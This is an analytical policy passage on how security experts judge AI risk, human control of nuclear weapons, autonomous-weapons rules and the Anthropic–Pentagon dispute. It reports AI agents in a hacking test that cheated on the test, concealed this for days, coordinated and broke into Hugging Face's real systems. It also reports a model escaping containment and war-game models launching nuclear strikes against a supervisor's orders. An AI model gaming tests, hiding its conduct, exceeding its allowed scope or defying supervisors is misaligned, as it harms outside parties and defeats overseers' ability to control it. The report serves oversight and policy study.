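Regaining control could be difficult too. None of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended limits. Almost half said it would depend entirely on how the operators had set up the system.

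### Why a shared estimate would not settle policy

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent of respondents, set the limit below 1 percent. But 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

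Suppose everyone agreed that pursuing AI leadership carried a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. The respondents would still divide over whether to continue.

| Limit on acceptable risk | Share of respondents | View of a 3 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 35% | Too high |
| 1 to under 5 percent | About 15% | Depends on the exact limit |
| 5 percent or more | 26% | Acceptable |
| No limit named | 24% | Unknown |

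The Pentagon planner and the State Department negotiator would have the same difficulty. Suppose the planner would accept up to a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI, and the negotiator up to 1 percent. If both put the risk at 3 percent, the planner would continue and the negotiator would stop until someone found a way to make AI safer. New research that moved their estimate to 2 or 8 percent would not change either recommendation. They would agree only if the estimate fell below 1 percent or rose above 10.

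The planner and the negotiator may set different limits partly because they disagree about other facts. The planner might think that falling behind China carries a 10 percent chance of something equally terrible, while the negotiator thinks the chance is 1 percent. Each would then be choosing what they believe is the smaller danger, and their values could be the same. Asking officials what they expect to happen if the United States does not lead would show how much of their disagreement comes from these beliefs. If they agreed about that as well, the remaining disagreement would come from values, such as how bad they think life under Chinese dominance would be compared with millions of deaths.

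### How many think the risk is already too high

In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 56 people, about half the sample, gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they consider acceptable. Of these, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
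|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61 percent is therefore about 34 people out of 111. Nine of them chose the same range for the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept, so their answers do not show whether they thought the risk was too high. A respondent who chose 1 to 5 percent for both, for example, might estimate the risk at 2 percent and accept up to 4, or estimate it at 4 and accept only 2.

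Parts of the report claim more than these numbers support. The discussion of the findings says that most experts believe risk levels "right now already exceed their own personal threshold", but only 45 percent of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their threshold. The estimates also do not describe today's risk, because IST asked about a catastrophe at any time before 2050.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of risk. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe from any source, but the limit they gave was for the risk worth taking to lead in AI. An official might expect a 6 percent chance of catastrophe if the United States races and 5 percent if it does not, because Chinese AI could also cause one. If her limit is 3 percent, she would count among those who think the risk is too high, even though an American pause would lower it by only one percentage point.

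At least 25 of these professionals, or 23 percent of the whole sample, expect more risk than they think society should accept. That is a lot of people, given that the question concerned the deaths of more than 10 million. But it does not establish that a majority of the sample thinks so, and it is even weaker evidence about the wider security community. The 55 people who did not answer both questions could change the true share substantially in either direction.

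### Arthur Compton and the atmosphere

IST's foreword compares these judgements to one the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, while leading part of the American atomic bomb project. His colleagues had asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Reiner and Shanahan write that Compton had to estimate the probability and then decide whether to proceed.

Accounts of this history conflict. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who studied the problem, later said there had never been any such probability, because the reaction was impossible. Even a 1 percent limit, which about a third of IST's respondents would consider too high, is more than 3,000 times the one Buck reported.

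The comparison is useful because in both cases a few people accept a danger on behalf of everyone, partly out of fear of a rival. But Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate how much heat an explosion would produce and how fast the air would lose it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave. IST's 33 percent is the middle of a wide range of opinions, and averaging more opinions would not give it the basis in theory that Compton's colleagues had.

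The atomic test was also a single event, whereas AI companies keep releasing new models. Suppose each leading model carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and companies built ten a year until 2050. Each model would pass a 1 percent limit if regulators judged it separately, but the total risk over 24 years would be about 21 percent. A government that wanted to use a limit like Compton's would have to apply it to the combined risk from all models, including other countries', and no single official controls them all.

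### What happened in July 2026

Soon after the survey closed, several developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had acted on real systems when they were supposed to stay within tests. The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told the Senate that roughly 1,200 of them began communicating on a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

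Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model did most of the work in the breach and that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Respondents had disagreed about whether warning signs would appear. In this case they did, and the company did not act on them in time. Several respondents had similarly said that there is no agreed process for deciding how to respond to a warning.

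The incident was a loss of control under the bill's definition, because the agents took risky actions that OpenAI did not intend. It was far from the extreme case of AI that nobody can stop. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the incident did not show that a model with an ordinary office task would attack another company. A sceptic could reasonably call it a badly contained test. But the agents cooperated on a large scale and concealed what they were doing, and many of the standard reassurances about AI depend on someone noticing such behaviour.

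Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a report that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, escaped containment. This gives Beijing its own reason to care about losing control of AI.

### How Washington responded

Revell (2026) reports in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House said it was monitoring the Hugging Face incident. On the same day, 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

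The draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it is weaker evidence that the incident changed minds than it seems. The bill also probably would not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to report only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only for systems they offer to others. The July break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

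There is a decent argument for exempting tests, since companies might test less aggressively if they had to report every failure. But the exemption should end when an agent reaches a computer outside the test. The bill was still in committee at the end of November.

Other members of Congress pressed OpenAI directly. A House subcommittee asked for a briefing in August. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation in September and that the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Congress has often failed to pass much narrower technology laws, so these proposals are better evidence that members are concerned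 than that such policies are likely.

The September hearing suggests that the incident did not settle the argument over racing. The Republican Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." The Democrat Gary Peters also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. His colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let uncontrolled agents loose in its own economy. All three had heard the same testimony about the break-in, but they disagreed about what to expect from Beijing.

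Security officials mostly treated the problem as one of cyber defence:

- In September, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure, as Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reports. The government wanted to use more AI there for defence.
- In October, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, but Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that they are voluntary.
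- In November, a White House task force discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. The law behind the sharing of information about cyber threats was due to expire the next month.

These steps would also help against human attackers, so officials who rank loss of control low can easily support them. They would do little about gradual loss of control. The task force also had trouble finding expertise. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the task force, although that agency helped write the October advice.

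CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to require federal safety standards and independent testing. In a November letter to the director of national intelligence, they warned that the country's defences "are not keeping pace". *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the senators also raised banks' concerns about AI agents, which increasingly access customers' accounts. Several banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent is rogue or accessing data on a customer's behalf.

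## Human control over nuclear weapons and lethal force

Security professionals disagree about how much AI risk to accept, but they largely agree that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In the IST survey, 96 percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry launch orders.

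Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Support fell as the red lines extended further beyond nuclear weapons.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control NC3 | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
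| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation during operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No mass surveillance by AI | 52% |

A rule requiring human control over nuclear weapons would make the United States give up almost nothing, because no senior American official is publicly asking to let AI launch nuclear missiles. A ban on lethal force without human authorisation would be more restrictive. Navies already use guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, since sailors might react too slowly, and a strict ban could cover some of these guns.

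Respondents who left out a red line did not necessarily oppose it. Someone who opposes mass surveillance might not have proposed a ban on it because they thought it was unlikely to start a war. The 44 percent who did not propose a ban on unauthorised lethal force may include people who would forbid some autonomous weapons and allow others.

### From a sensor reading to a launch order

The 96 percent agreed about a decision that comes at the end of a long process. AI could take over more and more of what happens after satellites detect, for example, several hot plumes over the Pacific, while the president still gives the order. Reiner and Shanahan write in their foreword to the survey report that policy has kept launch decisions away from AI even as AI spreads through the systems for sensing, warning and advice.

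IST asked more detailed questions of 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Half thought the risks of adding current or near-term AI to NC3 outweighed the benefits, 21 percent were positive, and 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views. Their other answers suggest that their views depended a lot on what the AI would be used for.

The least controversial use of AI is combining satellite and radar data into one picture. Respondents saw better monitoring and warning as one of AI's clearest benefits, and there is a good argument that it would strengthen human control. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. Suppose officers need ten minutes to assess the data and eight to send and carry out an order, which leaves the president twelve minutes to think. If AI cuts the assessment to four minutes, the president has eighteen.

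Experts begin to disagree when the AI labels the plumes an attack. The label is only a warning, so it does not break the rule that humans decide, but it starts the few minutes they have to decide. When the 42 respondents ranked the risks of AI in nuclear systems, 62 percent put erroneous or ambiguous recommendations from AI in their top three. Some would trust a system that follows fixed rules an engineer can trace, but not a generative model. One wrote that with language models "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", which is impossible in that time. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they would have to train the system on simulations.

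Next, the AI could rank targets. The planner might see little danger in this, because officers can prepare target lists in peacetime and spend weeks checking them. The negotiator might worry about a list that the AI revises during a crisis. If the AI moved a command bunker in the enemy capital to the top, a president who wanted a limited strike might end up attacking the enemy's government.

The AI might then recommend a response. Respondents' trust in current AI was limited to protective functions and fell sharply for command authority. War games lend some support to their caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's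 orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. In both experiments the models acted as leaders rather than advisers, and those models are now well behind the best available. The results are a reason to test current systems in the same way before using them as advisers.

Suppose the AI presents the president with a single launch option and four minutes to accept it, and the president says yes. If human control means that a person holds the legal authority, this launch was under human control. But the president had no time to check the warning or ask for another option, so anyone who thinks control includes a real chance to refuse would say it was not. Two of the 96 percent could therefore give opposite answers about this case. A stricter rule would require that the person be able to discover, in the time available, that the AI was wrong.

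AI for conventional war is also hard to keep separate from AI for nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's programme to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that one of its priorities is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Software that officers came to trust for tracking trucks could therefore influence their judgments about nuclear missiles.

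### Automation bias and accidental war

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Among the 42 nuclear respondents, 62 percent included automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks, and the same share included erroneous recommendations. The two are most dangerous together, because a false alarm does little harm if someone rejects it.

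On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had registered as rocket exhaust.

Even when a human judges every alarm, the risk of mistakenly reporting an attack can depend heavily on how the officer does so, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year. An officer who checks each alarm against a separate radar, and wrongly confirms one in a thousand, would mistakenly report an attack about once in a thousand years. An officer who has learned to trust the system, and wrongly confirms one in ten, would do so about once a decade.

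An AI trained to recognise sunlight on clouds might have rejected the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 by itself. But officers who have seen an AI get thousands of routine events right may stop looking for its mistakes, and a real crisis is likely to be unlike anything in the AI's training. People under stress make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare officers with and without the AI in the same simulated crises.

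The respondents feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. One described "the launch of a nuclear weapon from errant data". Some worried that a weaker state might build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates even if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated one but kept a human crew in a bunker. A state that doubted it could retaliate after a nuclear strike would have the most reason to remove the crew, and it might have the least money for testing the system.

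When asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 percent of respondents supported confidence-building measures designed for AI, 62 percent supported red lines on particular uses, and 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone. Fifty-nine percent wanted to use AI to help verify treaties, for example by searching monitoring data for signs of a secret nuclear test. Two governments could begin by telling each other which nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) functions they will never give to AI. Neither could fully check the other's statement, but each would have to decide on its own limits to make one.

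### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to verify it. It covered only the decision to use the weapons, so on a literal reading both countries could let AI flag attacks, rank targets and recommend a response.

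Neither government appears to have renounced the Lima statement, but it does not legally bind President Trump. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding about keeping people involved in major military decisions, which is the closest thing to a renewal. This understanding covers more decisions than the Lima statement but may require less human control over each one, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

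Congress may put the nuclear rule into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Eight days earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt it. Under the committee's draft, an AI could choose every target as long as a person decided to launch.

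The draft has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The military would also have to log failures and near misses. These rules would help investigators determine whether a person really had control, which is harder to establish than who gave the order. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

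Most of this language came from two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so the basic idea has support in both parties. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The bill, *S. 4784* (2026), went on the Senate's calendar on 15 June. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate language would get through Congress.

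### When a weapon chooses its own targets

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A third kind of weapon falls between the two. It can select targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.

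These definitions depend on how people use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly find and track targets by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. An army could turn it into an autonomous weapon by changing the operator's orders, without changing the drone.

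Just Security also describes a case that the directive does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A commander selected the formation, but if the drones now hunt for individual tanks, software is deciding which ones belonged to it. If they hit the wrong vehicles, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible.

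The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define them. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a gun that defends a ship in open water needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But this flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to show that anyone has broken the standard.

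The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. A revision in January 2023 added ethical principles and a flowchart of the approvals a new weapon needs, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the process was already demanding. Three of the department's most senior officials had to certify that a weapon met 11 extra requirements, and no part of the department had tried to get a weapon approved this way.

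Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Meanwhile, it is creating an organisation to use autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo followed two months later. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June, but together with its rules on human control. If the command starts work before the directive is updated, its early practices may determine what counts as "appropriate" judgement.

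### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute brought the argument over human control to the courts in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military, including on classified networks, but its terms prohibited their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, as part of the Pentagon's push for speed, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

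Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court's account of the dispute, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

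In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

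Amodei also called the Pentagon's threats contradictory. Officials had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use an emergency production law to force it to remove its safeguards. Using that law would imply that the military needed Claude.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that no company would "dictate the terms" of the military's operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in those decisions and that its exceptions covered only two broad kinds of use. The Pentagon also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the exceptions had not hindered the military's use of Claude so far.

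Anthropic's two exceptions closely match the two red lines with the least support in the IST survey. Respondents answered after the dispute became public, which may have affected their views. If Anthropic had refused only to let Claude launch nuclear weapons, nearly the whole security community would probably have supported it.

The dispute was also about who should set the limits, which the survey did not measure. The planner could believe that a person should authorise every lethal strike and still object to a company enforcing that rule, since voters cannot remove its chief executive. The negotiator could reply that the main American limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, so "any lawful use" may allow more next year than it does now. If Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, any lawful use would have to keep operators in control,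 and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on its own terms.

Each side has won in court. Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two different laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

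On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic's refusal. It took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The case concerned whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Claude, so the court did not decide whether autonomous weapons are safe enough to use.

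On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). An October article by Vincent reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". This was another split within the security community, since current officials had made the designation.

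In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). A win might come too late to restore the company's military work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Other suppliers can learn from this that they may lose more than the contract if they refuse to allow a particular use.

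### International talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023, the UN set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons, and no such ban was in force in December 2026.

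More than 120 countries have endorsed the goal of a treaty that would keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, according to Quaranto's article for the Kroc Institute. The United States and a few other military powers oppose negotiating one, calling it premature or unnecessary. The United States would also be giving up much more than most of the 120 would. A treaty without these powers would leave out many of the armed forces most likely to use weapons that lack such control, but it might still make those weapons less acceptable and harder to sell.

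A separate series of summits on military AI has aimed for voluntary principles instead. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

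## What building a consensus would require

Security experts readily agree that a person should decide on any nuclear launch. To agree on harder questions, such as whether to race China or seek limits, they would have to address the reasons they disagree, which need different remedies. Measuring how much AI speeds up submarine research would help a Pentagon planner who doesn't know, but a general who has seen the measurement and still plans as if it were 2023 needs something else. Two officials who have all the facts but accept different levels of risk may need a bargain.

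### Forecasts from the AI companies

Pruet and colleagues want AI companies to supply technical facts, as nuclear scientists once did. They write that looking back at finished models is "not very useful on its own" because governments need advance warning. They also call for large studies of how much the newest models speed up science, since very few measurements exist.

Even finished models are hard to measure, because many tasks that a model fails at first become possible when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. Suppose an agent produces a working sensor design in 5 percent of attempts when each attempt costs $10, 20 percent at $100 and 35 percent at $1,000. A report that gave only the first figure would make the agent look harmless, but the trend suggests a success rate of about 50 percent at $10,000, which a navy could easily afford.

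The company could publish that prediction before anyone paid for the expensive test. Officials who can't assess the engineering could then judge the company by how many of its last twenty predictions came true. The government should choose the tasks, though, because a company could build a good record by predicting only what it already knew.

Many of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would be uneasy about relying on the companies at all. In written comments, they complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government depends on vendors it cannot check. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several wanted the government to pay for research into where AI fails. They preferred sharing information with companies over launching a new Manhattan Project, which they thought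 would tie the country to a few firms.

A company that wants a contract may exaggerate what its model can do, and one that fears regulation may understate the same ability. Officials therefore can't correct for a vendor's bias by discounting everything it tells them.

Nuclear scientists had interests too. In 1957, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence urged President Eisenhower to reject a ban on nuclear tests, which would have stopped much of their laboratory's work. But the government owned the weapons laboratories, so it could ask Los Alamos to check a claim from its rival at Livermore. It has no comparable way to make Google check a claim about OpenAI's unreleased models.

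### Who could check the companies

IST's respondents blamed chronic underinvestment in testing, and some said the government had no independent means of evaluating AI. That slightly overstates the problem, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The center found the models less capable than leading American ones and much easier to hijack.

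Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but testing an American company's unreleased model requires the company's help. The US government can therefore examine some Chinese AI more freely than its own suppliers' best models. The Pentagon's testing office might fill part of this gap if its budget is not cut as proposed.

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six employees of METR, a testing organisation, would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

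A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Outsiders with this much access can find things a company would miss or prefer not to publish. Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's agents cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in comes from METR. METR now works inside both companies, so it might also be able to compare them if the two agreements allow the same tests.

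This arrangement is weaker than bank examination, however. A bank examiner works for a regulator that has a legal right to see the books and can order changes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could presumably withdraw.

Redactions are a particular problem for defence. If an evaluator learned that a model had found a new way into military networks, the company would have good reason to keep the details out of a public report, even though defence planners need those details most. Evaluators could give an unredacted copy to officials with security clearances, but their evaluations would still mostly cover whether models behave safely. Finding out whether AI doubles the pace of sensor research would take defence laboratories with the right equipment.

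Better checks would help most with disputes about what AI can do now, less with those about forecasts, and hardly at all with those about Beijing's intentions.

### Feeling what the facts mean

An interviewee told Pruet and colleagues about a "visceral belief gap", in which people accept a fact without acting on it. A commander may agree that an AI agent can break into a network within an hour, then approve a plan that gives the defenders a week to respond. An IST respondent similarly complained that the security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".

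Shanahan, the retired general who co-wrote the IST foreword, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Decision-makers who have only heard these claims have little basis for choosing between them. A commander who spent a morning watching an AI agent plan a supply route that sends trucks over a bridge too weak to hold them would probably learn more than from another briefing. Pruet and colleagues want officials to have places where they can safely experiment like this.

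RAND has tried to give officials practice at handling a crisis through its Day After AGI exercises. Players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend a response. Girven, who works on the project, reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

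*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

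The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules. Some considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about what to do next, in line with their earlier judgements. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up absolute advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

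Participants in a scenario about biology also agreed more readily on what they needed to know than on what to do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations again depended on their prior judgements, such as whether AI merely helps weapon makers or changes what they can do. Yet they identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

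The exercises seem better at showing people why they disagree than at bringing them to agreement. That is still useful, because a planner who learns that his whole case depends on a lasting first-mover advantage can look for evidence on whether the advantage would last.

Direct experience with AI is also limited as a way to build consensus. Most of IST's respondents use AI tools several times a week, but they were still deeply divided over loss of control and acceptable risk. Experience also goes out of date. An officer who saw a model invent a map reference in 2024 may dismiss a newer model that no longer makes that mistake.

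A vivid exercise can also mislead. After two hours on a crisis in which AGI may be a year away, players could come away thinking that timeline is likely, whatever the evidence. RAND could pair the exercise with a scenario in which the company's claim turns out to be false and the government has wasted billions. It could also ask players for their estimates before the session, just after it and six months later, which would help show whether they had learned something or had only been frightened.

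*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The paper came out nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so there may already be a natural test of the exercise's effect. It would be worth asking the players whether it changed anything they did in July.

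### Different questions about the same technology

People who share facts and experience can still misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. Some IST respondents complained that officials treat AI as a tool to buy, when it is closer to an environment that changes deterrence and the time available for decisions. A procurement officer with the first view asks which model is cheapest, while a strategist with the second asks what happens when every country has one.

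The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol, where speakers defined AGI in three ways. One described it as an almost unlimited supply of programmers, another as "deception machines" that would keep governments confused, and a third as a system that automates AI research. These definitions suggest an economic policy, an intelligence policy and a safety policy, respectively.

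*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, sorts the debate into three competing "AI tribes", then asks military leaders to see competition over AGI as an existential contest for the future of civilisation. The classification is helpful, but readers who disagree with the conclusion will see the article as a fourth tribe's attempt to win support.

RAND's *Framing the Challenge* has a more modest aim, "analytic common ground" that doesn't require settling definitions. The most developed attempt is the RAND paper that Fudan University translated, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Joel Predd and four colleagues. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security architecture, meaning arrangements that keep rival powers stable enough for anyone to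 build that way of living. In Yuan's summary, the paper centres on agency and "optionality", or keeping choices open.

This gives the two camps a common test, which is whether a policy would leave people and states able to change course later. The planner and the negotiator could both accept the test and still disagree about a crash programme. The planner would argue that falling behind China would end American self-determination, while the negotiator would argue that an uncontrolled AI would end self-determination for everyone.

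The test rules out an automatic system for launching nuclear weapons. It also rules out a plan to keep China permanently subordinate, which would take away the self-determination that the paper says both countries want to protect. The June memorandum's promise of an "enduring" advantage is hard to reconcile with that goal. A consensus that required no concessions would be easier to accept but would resolve fewer disagreements.

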